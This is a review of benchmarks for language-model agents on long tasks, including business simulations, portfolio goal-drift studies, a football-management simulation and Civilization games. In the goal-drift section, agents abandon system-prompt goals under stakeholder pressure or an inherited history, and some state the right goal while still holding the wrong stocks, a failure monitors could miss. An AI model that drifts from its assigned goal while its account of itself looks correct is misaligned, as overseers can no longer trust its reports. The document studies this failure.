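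The criticism applies most to the dollar amounts and the ranking of the leading models, which differ partly in how persistently they negotiate. Not every concession is unrealistic, since a human salesperson might also match a competitor's quote without seeing proof. The criticism matters less for breakdowns. Credulous suppliers did not cause agents to send someone to unpack goods that had not arrived, and they can't explain why agents still go wrong in simulations where suppliers and customers follow fixed rules.

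Chen and colleagues found many failures under such rules. Even counting each model's best run, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and a simple program without a language model beat them all. Most agents made valid tool calls and database queries throughout but struggled to maintain a coherent strategy, which is harder to notice than an outright breakdown.

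### Agents that slow down

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured this over a simulated year of running an online shop. The agent lists products from a catalogue of 98,843 real items, sets prices and passes each order on to a supplier, so it holds no stock. It starts with 2,000 renminbi in cash and a deposit of 1,000, and can act once every 12 hours, for 730 decision windows in all. Eight models ran the shop three times each in two harnesses. ReAct is a minimal loop around the shop's 26 tools, and Hermes adds planning, memory and code execution.

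Shi and colleagues distinguish operational coherence from strategic coherence. An agent has operational coherence if it keeps running the shop and follows up on earlier decisions. It has strategic coherence if its decisions keep serving the final goal and it changes its policy when the evidence changes.

The operational measure, the Sustained Window Rate, is based on the share of decision windows in which the agent made at least one call to the shop's tools. This share is calculated for every 30-day stretch of the year, and the lowest value is the rate. An agent that acts in every window for eleven months but in only a tenth of them for one month scores about 10%, so a long period of inactivity lowers the score even if the yearly average is high. The next table shows results under Hermes, along with those of three human participants and a rule-based program.

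| | Sustained Window Rate | Share of active windows, month by month | Final net assets (thousand renminbi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100% | – | 217.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.2% | fell from 64% to 31% | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.1% | nearly 100% until February, then 81% and 77% in the last two months | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 70–87% all year | 24.7 |
| Rule-based program | 100% | – | 24.5 |
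| Kimi K2.6 | 17.8% | recovered to 78% and 74% only in the last two months | 24.0 |

The human participants had never run an online shop, yet the best combination of model and harness reached only 27.3% of their average. The participants made about 8,300 tool calls each. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 7,300 in the minimal harness, but no other model made more than about 2,000 in either harness.

Activity alone does not explain the results, though. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most of any model despite being inactive for much of the year, while the rule-based program never missed a check but earned less than half as much. GPT-5.6 Sol acted less regularly under Hermes than under ReAct but earned more. The rank correlation between the Sustained Window Rate and final net assets, calculated from the published averages, is 0.60 under ReAct and 0.31 under Hermes. With only eight models, either correlation could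 be due to chance. The rate also counts pointless checks as activity but not sensible decisions to leave things alone.

How an agent uses its remaining calls is therefore informative. Under ReAct, supply checks rose from 14% to 34% of Qwen3.7-Max's calls as its total activity fell. The agent was still reacting to suppliers' problems but had largely stopped looking for new products or changing prices. In one Hermes run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it still had useful things to do. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. An activity count would record this inactivity but not the wrong judgement about the business that led to it.

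Claude Opus 4.8 slowed down over time in two quite different simulations. In MerchantBench under Hermes, its shop shrank from 46 products to eight over the year. In the start-up simulation, Chen and colleagues saw it explore widely at first and become more passive once it had built up cash. It gained more customers than Claude Fable 5 early on but had none left midway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base and continued to adjust its strategy. Three runs per setting are too few to establish a trait, but the similarity suggests that the slowdown may come from the model as well as the task.

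This tendency has little chance to appear in a short game. Cattle Trade requires a decision at every turn and ends within 60 turns. In a simulated business, an agent can always do nothing, and on most days that does very little harm.

### Busy with the wrong policy

The same Claude Opus 4.8 shop also shows how one mistake can become a lasting policy. In one run, the agent inferred that if it removed weak products, their customers would buy the remaining ones. In this simulation each product has its own demand, so removing one does not increase demand for the others. The agent saved the idea to its memory and kept acting on it, going from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Each removal was defensible on its own. Falling sales should have cast doubt on the theory, but the agent did not test it.

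Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler memory error. On day 282, with 83 days left, it recorded day 285 as the end of the run and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It corrected the date only after day 285 had passed. Shi and colleagues found that the human participants adapted more. They moved to more expensive products as they gained cash, and went back to cheap, high-volume ones when the expensive ones did worse than expected. Three of the models, including GLM-5.2, stayed at roughly the same price level all year.

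*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) penalizes agents especially heavily for failing to learn from experience. An agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with eight employees and $200,000, and earns money by taking jobs from clients. About a third of the clients at least triple the amount of work once the agent accepts a job, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. These clients pay well and nothing marks them, so the agent has to identify them from its own record of failures.

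Twelve models ran the company three times each. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 averaged more than $1 million, while seven models ended with less money than they started with. He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to bad clients that the agent failed to detect. Half the models accepted bad jobs more often than they would have by picking at random.

Agents' use of their notebooks was the strongest predictor of success, but agents sometimes acted against what they had written. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job could be finished on time and a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Grok 4.20 recorded that its money was running out, then, with six days of cash left, accepted work from a client for whom it had never completed a job. Even Claude Opus 4.6 once accepted a job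 from a client on its blacklist.

He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. But the system prompt instructed agents to keep jobs running at all times, and to run several at once when possible, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have abandoned its own rule to follow the prompt. The missing inspections are harder to explain this way, because nothing in the prompt called for skipping them.

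An agent that never adapts can still do reasonably well. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn, accepted 12 bad jobs and failed at all of them. It finished fifth, with an average of $394,000 and no bankruptcies, because it completed enough other jobs to cover the losses. Its final balance alone would not show that it had learned nothing about its clients.

The kind of business also affects which model looks best. *EcoGym* (2026), from the phone maker OPPO, describes three simulations that each last a year: running a vending business (at most four actions a day), working as a freelancer who must avoid burnout (at most five), and managing a content platform that loses users unless the agent intervenes (at most one). Gemini 3 Pro came first in vending and freelancing and second on the platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the platform but last of nine models in freelancing.

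The rank correlations calculated from the published results are 0.40 between vending and the platform, 0.20 between vending and freelancing, and −0.32 between freelancing and the platform. The true correlations could be higher, because several models are too close to separate with three to five runs each. But if rankings on long tasks agree this poorly, no short game can predict all of them well. A short game would need to be matched to a particular kind of long task.

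### Pressure on a stated goal

In a business simulation, it is often unclear whether an agent has drifted from its goal or is just pursuing it badly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, removed this ambiguity by giving agents a goal that divides the available actions into right and wrong ones. The agent manages a stock portfolio, and the system prompt gives it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some stocks suit that goal, and others suit the competing goal of maximising profit. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent receives news articles and stakeholder e-mails favouring the competing goal, but none that order it to change goals.

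The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure:

goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share under pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. If the share rises under pressure, the score is zero. A separate score measures drift through inaction, when the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer suit its goal.

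When the system prompt gave maximising profit as the goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps. With the emissions goal, their scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The high scores may therefore reflect uncertainty about whose wishes counted, since a human fund manager might also listen to stakeholders who write in every quarter.

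In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, then notice that the fund had reached a set size and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all its runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and was at worst slightly slow to sell the old ones. Overall, the models drifted more through inaction than through wrong purchases.

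Arike and colleagues then tested whether length itself caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single filler message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier answers with random text, drift increased with the number of replaced answers. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. The result fits the altered-history experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which earlier errors made new ones more likely.

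In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Under the original pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and gave its history to the newer models. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. Models that reason before answering generally resisted better, though not all recovered fully.

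Menon and colleagues also reversed the order of the goals in the test that requires a change of course, so the agent had to cut emissions first and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o mini played the 32-step emissions phase and the ten steps after it, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others stated the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Someone monitoring the agent could miss this failure, because its explanations and latest purchases both look correct. The failure may also matter when one model takes over a long task from another.

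These experiments still involve only tens of steps, and the pressure is more one-sided than in most workplaces. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to put insured patients first but pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent may have a good reason to depart from that goal, so the score partly measures a model's willingness to follow a questionable order. The effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the environment.

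Menon and colleagues also checked whether a simpler test could predict resistance to drift. It identified the two models most resistant to drift but got much of the order below them wrong. The test put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, applied no other pressure, and recorded which goal the agent followed over ten steps. The top two, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models most prone to drift. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very poorly, yet they had held up better than Qwen in several of the longer tests.

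## Delayed payoffs and why early leaders change

Breakdowns and drift make an agent worse as a run goes on. But rankings can also change with the length of the run when every agent stays competent, because some decisions cost money now and earn it back later. An agent that makes many such decisions looks weak at first, so a short test will underrate it.

### A saver and two investors

Suppose three agents run vending machines for 60 days. Each starts with one machine and $300. Each machine earns $10 a day, and an additional one costs $300 and has no resale value. The score is the agent's cash at the end. The saver never buys a machine. The planner buys one whenever it has $300 but stops after day 30. The expander does the same but never stops.

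| | Cash, day 20 | Cash, day 40 | Cash, day 60 | Machines at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | $500 | $700 | $900 | 1 |
| Planner | $150 | $600 | $1,400 | 4 |
| Expander | $150 | $80 | $190 | 11 |

The saver leads until day 43. The planner's growth compounds because each new machine helps pay for the next. The planner needs 15 days to afford its third machine and only ten for its fourth. The expander grows fastest but ends up with the least money. A machine has to run for 30 days to earn back its price, so every purchase after day 30 is a loss. To avoid such losses, an agent has to know when the run ends and change its policy well before then.

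This test can be shortened in two ways, each with a different flaw. One is to compare cash on day 20 of the 60-day run, which puts the saver first and the planner level with the expander. The other is to run a separate game that ends on day 20. No machine can pay for itself in that game, so a planner that knows the end date buys nothing and ties with the saver at $500. The expander finishes behind them, but the scores can't distinguish an agent that has worked out the payback time from one that never invests.

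Short games also contain delayed payoffs. A chess player can give up a piece for an attack that succeeds ten moves later, and in Cattle Trade an early purchase is worth nothing until the set is complete. The length of the delay matters relative to the length of the game, since a 60-turn game can't contain an investment that takes 200 turns to produce a benefit.

### Which decision caused the loss

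Credit assignment, best known as a difficulty in training, is the problem of working out which earlier decisions produced a later result. *RELACE* (2026), which proposes a training method for language-model agents, explains that a final outcome shows how well a run went overall but gives little guidance about individual decisions. An agent has the same problem during a long run because it has to decide what to change while the results of its earlier choices are still coming in.

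*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies this problem with a simulation in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six regular restaurant and catering customers. In some versions, these regular customers order less when deliveries fall short. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, they order two-thirds less. The agent can prevent this by switching on a rule that buys missing goods locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price. Each business also has a normal version that looks identical on the first day, so the researchers could check whether agents changed course because of the customers or would have done so anyway.

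In 69 of the 323 runs with reacting customers (21%), agents wrote down the link between falling orders and their own short deliveries. They also protected all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of those 69 runs. Grok 4.7 noted the link in 26 runs but never acted in time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and switched on protection on day 71. These figures somewhat exaggerate the failure, because an agent that protects its customers early has no drop in orders to diagnose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was covering 93.5% of the relevant orders by day 14.

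One run of Gemini 4 Argon is an example of good credit assignment. The agent had protected two customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the other four, whose orders had roughly halved, and protected those four the same morning. The comparison worked because the agent's own decision was almost the only difference between the two groups.

The models often recognized that they needed more stock but didn't order it. After weeks with many empty shelves, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in their notes that they should order more stock in 50 cases, but raised their orders in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the orders described in the notes, the business ended the quarter better off by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Across all versions of the simulation, only three of 16 models earned more than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. GPT-6 Astra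 earned the most of any model, $7,749, while a script that follows ordinary wholesale practice made $10,795.

### Twenty years at a football club

In FM-Bench the delays are much longer. Wang and colleagues give the agent 26 tools and one of 16 football clubs to manage for 20 simulated years. Every club first drafts a squad of 25 from the same pool of players, with the same budget of 100 million credits. The agent then trades players, negotiates contracts, picks line-ups and invests in the stadium, training facilities and youth academy. Each season, the simulation pauses for decisions on 13 fixed dates, such as the opening of the transfer window, and about six more times for events like injuries and incoming offers. A full run has 340 to 400 of these pauses.

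Much of the information the agent needs is hidden. Scouts report a player's ability as a range, and each scout has a permanent bias. Sellers have a secret minimum price, and a rejected bid raises it. The club's board fires managers who miss its targets or let the finances worsen. An agent that loses its job or goes bankrupt can restart up to three times, but each restart lowers its score.

The rival clubs all use one scripted manager, set to easy, medium or hard for five clubs each. (In a separate version the models compete in one league.) The final score adds three terms:

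S = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is total honours, with 100 points for a league title and 20 for a top-four finish. V is the growth in the club's net worth and M is the value of its squad, both in millions of credits, adjusted for inflation and based on the last three seasons. If the club has lost value, the second term is negative. The logarithms make repeated success worth less, so a first title adds 17.7 points and a second adds 8.7. Honours count from every season, so a few strong seasons at the end can't make up for 15 poor years. A run that ends for good after t years keeps only 0.8 × (t/20)^1.5 of a positive score, or 28% at the halfway point.

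Fifteen models played on three seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the simulated world, including its players and random events. The table shows selected averages and standard deviations over the three seeds. The results for the people are from single runs.

| Manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Script that can read the hidden information | 95.5 ± 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 ± 5.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 ± 0.2 |
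| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 ± 2.5 |
| Best human player | 74.6 |
| Second human player | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 ± 22.7 |
| Careful script without hidden information | 17.1 ± 12.3 |
| Script that never acts | −0.9 ± 1.9 |
| Script that acts at random | −17.2 ± 2.5 |

All the models reached year 20 on every seed. The three scripts without hidden information used up their restarts in seven of nine runs, and so did four of the six human players, who all scored below the careful script. None of the people had played before, and each played only once. Their most frequent complaint was about credit assignment, because they couldn't tell which decision had caused a losing season. One player kept losing with the strongest available team, then won with a weaker one after injuries forced changes, and never found out why. Another found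 the early stops easy to click through, and the losses came seasons later.

### The standings after five years

For one of the three seeds, Wang and colleagues published every model's score at five-year intervals. The rank correlation of these scores with the final order was 0.19 at year 5, 0.48 at year 10 and 0.78 at year 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led at years 5 and 10 but finished twelfth. Claude Fable 5 rose from fifth at year 5 to first, and Grok 4.5 rose from thirteenth to third.

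This is the most direct evidence so far that early results can mislead. But the data don't quite support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a shorter horizon would have ranked a different set of models, because the early scores are snapshots from 20-year runs, like the cash on day 20 in the vending example. An agent that is building an academy in year 3 is expected to score lower at that point than one that isn't. In a game that ended after five years, a good agent would not build the academy, and nobody has tested whether the ranking from such a game would match the 20-year one.

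The models' scores were also still close at year 5. Nine of the fifteen scored between 31.1 and 34.0, so a single lucky season could move a model several places. The rise from 0.19 to 0.78 is partly due to the scoring method, because honours won by year 15 count toward the final score.

A single seed is enough to show that large reversals happen, but not how often. Even if the 15 models are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95% range from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, which includes both a worthless predictor and a fairly good one. The final order on one seed is also a noisy measure of which model is better. Its correlation with the order of the three-seed averages is 0.78, even though that seed supplies a third of the data in those averages.

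The year-5 standings had a correlation of 0.49 with those averages and only 0.19 with this run's final standings. They were therefore a better guide to the models' general strength than to how this run ended, but with 15 models the difference could be chance. Someone choosing a model cares about general strength, so five-year results from several seeds might predict more than the 0.19 suggests, though probably still too little to choose among the top few.

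### What the better managers did

Wang and colleagues also looked for behaviour that went with high scores. Three measures had the same sign on every seed.

| Behaviour | Correlation with score | On each seed |
|---|---|---|
| Late investment: facility and academy actions per season in years 17–20, minus the rate in years 2–16 | −0.58 | −0.31, −0.34, −0.28 |
| Idle cash: season-end cash as a share of net worth | −0.50 | −0.74, −0.60, −0.34 |
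| Early renewal: months left on a contract when talks begin | +0.45 | +0.68, +0.18, +0.47 |

The late-investment measure reflects the difference between the planner and the expander. Claude Fable 5 cut its long-term investments from 2.4 per season to 0.8 as the end approached, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised its own from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. The saver's mistake is holding idle cash. The money is safe, but what the club gives up by holding it only becomes visible seasons later. Total spending on facilities was unrelated to the score. Claude Fable 5 opened contract talks a median of 18 months before expiry, compared with ten for Claude Opus 4.8.

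With 15 models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.52 or stronger to pass the usual 5% test, and only the one for late investment is. Late investment was one of several measures the researchers tried, and they dropped others because the sign changed between seeds. The link with idle cash is partly an effect of the scoring, which counts cash above three times the annual wage bill at only 30% of its value, so hoarding lowers the score directly. Token use had almost no relation to the score (−0.19), so it is unlikely that the better managers did well just by computing more.

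The vending example suggests that a short game can test whether an agent knows when to stop investing, although Wang and colleagues believe only a long benchmark can. A designer can fit the whole problem into 60 days by choosing investments that pay back in 30. Such a game would test whether an agent can do the arithmetic when the end is near and visible, but not whether it still remembers to do it after 300 stops of routine work.

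### Train now or bid now

Investing more is not always better, as a simulated labour market makes clear. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, had agents compete for freelance work over 100 rounds. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills, and an agent that trains earns nothing that round. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and each round of training closes a tenth of the gap to 1:

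new skill = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − old skill)

An agent that starts with a skill of 0.5 reaches 0.55 after one round of training and 0.83 after ten, so early rounds add the most. Skill improves the quality of the agent's work, which raises its public reputation, and clients choose by reputation and price. Training therefore benefits the agent only through jobs it wins later.

| Model | Share of rounds spent training | Total earnings |
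|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | $458 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | $443 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | $212 |

Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned the least. Among the other seven models, those that trained more tended to earn less (rank correlation −0.79). The models also priced their bids differently, so this correlation doesn't show that training was a mistake. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, won 93% of the jobs it bid for by asking for little more than half the posted budget. But the rules did make training a poor investment, because clients paid a flat fee regardless of quality and agents could also gain skill on the job. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, agents trained more as the rounds went on.

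The better test of judgement is whether an agent trains when it has little to lose by doing so. In simulated recessions, job budgets fell to $1 and few jobs appeared, so an agent gave up almost nothing by skipping a round of bids. GPT-5 agents with a standard prompt increased their training from 2.3% of rounds to 14.0%. Those prompted to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead increased theirs from 8.9% to 25.3%. In a separate comparison of prompts, the planning instructions alone raised average market share from 11.1% to 13.9%. If a few lines of prompt can change how far ahead an agent plans, a low score on a long task may partly reflect the instructions in the harness.

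### Reading a position by playing it forward

If early scores mislead because they leave out investments, a better early score would have to include them. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, tried to build such a score for Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players found cities, research technologies and fight or negotiate with their neighbours. The game displays a running score for each player. Across ten games, the researchers measured how well this score at every fifth turn predicted the player's final score.

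They compared it with a forecast from replays. The software saves a position, lets the game's built-in computer players finish the game from there eight times, and averages the final scores. A new city with no buildings adds little to the current score, but its later growth shows up in the replays.

| Length of game | Current score and final score | Replay forecast and final score | Pairs in which the current leader ends up behind |
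|---|---|---|---|
| 60 turns | 0.81 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 70 turns | 0.53 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 80 turns | 0.12 | 0.58 | 54% |

The first two columns of figures are correlations, averaged over the turns. In these results, the current score goes from a good predictor to a nearly useless one with 20 extra turns, and the replay forecast is a better predictor at every length.

Ten games per length is a small sample, though, and the trend doesn't continue in the paper's larger sample. In 40 games of 120 turns, the current leader ended up behind in only 26% of pairs, a smaller share than at any of the shorter lengths. The maps and the sampled turns differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the score always gets less reliable as games get longer. The stage of the game seems to matter more than its length. In the 120-turn games, the share of pairs in which the leader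 ended up behind fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. Different starting positions don't explain these reversals. When Liu and colleagues compared games their own agents played from the same start, the leader still ended up behind in about one pair in five until turn 69.

The researchers found misleading scores in ordinary board games too. In chess, the side ahead on material at some point in the game did worse in 16% of pairs, and in Othello the player with more discs did worse in 68%. Short games can therefore test whether an agent looks beyond the current score, at least over a few dozen moves.

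Current models are poor at judging Freeciv positions when the current score is misleading. The researchers showed five frontier models pairs of positions and asked which would lead to the better result. When the current score pointed the wrong way, the models were right in 26% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. Warning them that scores can mislead raised this only to 32% to 38%. In Othello, GPT-5.6 Sol got 81% of pairs right when the disc count was misleading, but only 49% when it was a good guide. It may have been applying the well-known advice to keep few discs early on without judging the position. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on replay results got 77.5% of the misleading Freeciv pairs right.

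Better judgement of positions did not lead to much better play. The researchers trained a Freeciv agent using the small model's judgements as a reward. With 80 turns left, the agent improved by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for one trained only on final scores. Over full 120-turn games, the best agent trained partly on the judgements averaged 23.4 points, while one trained on the ordinary running score averaged 23.3.

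The replay method could still be useful for shortening a long test. Testers could stop a business simulation after 50 days and have a standard program run each company to the end, which would give credit for investments that hadn't paid off yet. The result would measure the position the agent had reached, but not whether the agent could have managed it for another 450 days.

### A start-up that has to lose money first

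In the start-up simulation by Chen and colleagues, the agent must spend money early. It runs a company that sells subscription software, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the run ends. The agent works in weekly steps, writing Python code that can call 34 tools and query a database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients.

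The company's costs come immediately, but its returns come later. Research projects finish after an uncertain delay, subscribers pay on a monthly cycle, and unhappy customers harm the company's reputation before they cancel. The agent has to infer from its data what each of the 26 customer groups will pay and which advertising reaches that group. Sixteen models played three runs each.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
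|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

Four models outside the table, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, went bankrupt in every run. Ranking models by their best run favours bold strategies. An owner who cared most about keeping the company alive would prefer Qwen 3.7 Max to GPT-5.6 Sol.

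The program that beat all the agents is simple. It fixes its prices, sells to a single customer group, and spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. If cash drops to $100,000, it stops this spending. But the program had two advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same seed that the agents played and reported the best. It also knew which advertising channel worked best for its customers, which the agents had to find out. Its result shows that patient spending on one group pays off in this world, but it isn't a fair comparison with the agents.

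Early cash is a poor guide to the final result here. Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 of its best run, while GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point and finished its best run with $33,000. Each week the agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and the accuracy of those forecasts looks like a more promising early measure. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which later went bankrupt in all their runs. The comparison covers only five models from the two ends of the ranking, so it doesn't show whether forecasts can separate models of similar strength. But forecasts directly test whether an agent understands what its spending will lead to, and their errors can be measured within eight weeks.

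Every model lost money in the 50-day version, and the agents knew how short the run would be. If no profit was possible in that time, the best policy was to spend very little and keep most of the million, as the saver does in the 20-day vending game. A large loss would then mean that the agent had not adjusted to the early end. If a profit was possible, the agents failed to find it. Either way, they had trouble with a run a tenth as long, so length can't be the whole difficulty.

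A second experiment supports this more clearly because it keeps the length at 500 days. The simulation includes a competitor that keeps raising the quality customers expect, partly in response to the agent's improvements. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

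## Monitoring and follow-through in Civilization, StarCraft and Minecraft

Large strategy games fall between the arenas and the simulated businesses. Each game has a winner and ends in one session, but it takes hundreds of decisions, and early decisions limit later options. Researchers can also use these games to count how often an agent checks on its rivals and how often it carries out its own plans, which a final score does not show.

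*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Civilization VI, and *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used Civilization V. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Freeciv, an open-source counterpart to the commercial Civilization series. Liu and colleagues found the running score in Freeciv misleading. StarCraft II is a real-time war game, and one of its newest tests comes from *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Minecraft has no set length or opponent, so the table instead includes the survival game built for testing agents in *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

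| Game | Decisions per game | Real time | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 583–850 in the four games won | 11–17 minutes | one built-in computer player |
| Freeciv | 150 turns, with an action for each active city and unit | – | two built-in players, barbarians and pirates |
| Civilization V | about 378 turns, with one strategic review in each | about 1.5 hours of model time (estimate) | three built-in players |
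| Civilization VI | thousands of tool calls over as many as 300 turns or more | 2–8 hours | built-in players |
| ASIWorld | 1,935–18,439 actions | 7 hours | 13 other agents in the same world |

A StarCraft game lasts a quarter of an hour, while a game of Civilization VI can take as long as a run of the first vending-machine test. In every game except ASIWorld, the opponents are built-in programs that respond to an agent's moves but don't learn from them.

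### Information the agent has to ask for

Andrews and colleagues connected agents to Civilization VI through 76 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside software. Ordinary code, rather than a second language model, converts the game state into text. The agent learns only what it requests, whereas a human player sees the map, the scores and each unit's health without asking. Each request takes time and uses up part of the agent's context window.

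Every agent received the same playbook of more than 200 lines. It included targets, such as four or five cities by turn 100, and advice to check all players' progress toward victory every 20 turns. The game has six ways to win, and a rival can come close to one, such as a religious victory, without anything happening near the agent's own cities.

The study's first measure is the Proactive Monitoring Rate:

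monitoring rate = calls that check the strategic situation / all calls, except housekeeping such as ending a turn

It was between 0.96% and 2.13% for the four models. Agents checked victory progress only once every 30 to 75 turns, about four to ten times a game. In all 20 games they lost, a check 20 turns before the end would have revealed the rival's approaching win. In eight of those games, the agent never checked during the last 20 turns.

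The agents checked within a 20-turn window in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. Evenly spaced checks at the observed intervals would fall within such a window 27% to 67% of the time, so the agents don't seem to have become much more watchful as the danger grew. Their overall monitoring rate did not rise toward the end of the game either.

Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more checks would have prevented these defeats. Twenty turns may be too few to stop a rival that is about to win. The study also had no scripted player using the same tools, which could have shown how much monitoring good play requires. Some of the failure comes from the interface, since a harness that displayed victory progress every 20 turns would remove that part. But managers also have to seek out much of the information they need, so the habit of not checking could matter in a business too.

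### Plans that agents don't carry out

At the end of each turn, the agent fills in a diary. One of its five fields is for concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. The second measure compares these commitments with what the agent then does:

follow-through = (commitments carried out + half of those partly carried out) / all commitments

An agent that makes ten commitments, carries out five and partly carries out two scores 60%. Andrews and colleagues call the measure the Reflection–Action Gap, although a higher score means a smaller gap. They used a window of ten turns and also tried windows of five and twenty.

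| | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| All three | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

Agents carried out some plans late, but after 20 turns they had still done nothing on 27.5% of their commitments. The commitments they failed to carry out within ten turns included "Check victory progress". He and colleagues described the same gap between plans and actions in individual runs of their start-up simulation, and these figures suggest that it is common.

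The measure can't distinguish forgetting a plan from dropping it for a good reason, such as an enemy army on the site of a planned city. The playbook also requires plans, so agents may write some just to fill the field. The results cover 142 commitments from 27 diary entries, which the researchers did not choose at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted and labelled the commitments. One researcher independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92.

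### Three wins in 23 games

The study includes 23 games with complete logs that used the fixed setup and reached a natural end or the turn limit. Agents won three, all by science victory. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight games and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of six, while GPT-5.4 lost all eight and Kimi K2.5 its only one. If all four models were equally strong, differences at least this large would still occur about half the time (p = 0.53). Andrews and colleagues therefore call the data a pilot and decline to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most wins but the lowest follow-through, so these results don't support treating follow-through as a predictor of winning.

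Better data would be expensive. Researchers would need about 60 games per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that wins 10% of its games from one that wins 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. At $31 to $229 in fees per game, each model would cost roughly $1,900 to $14,000 to test and need 120 to 480 hours of play.

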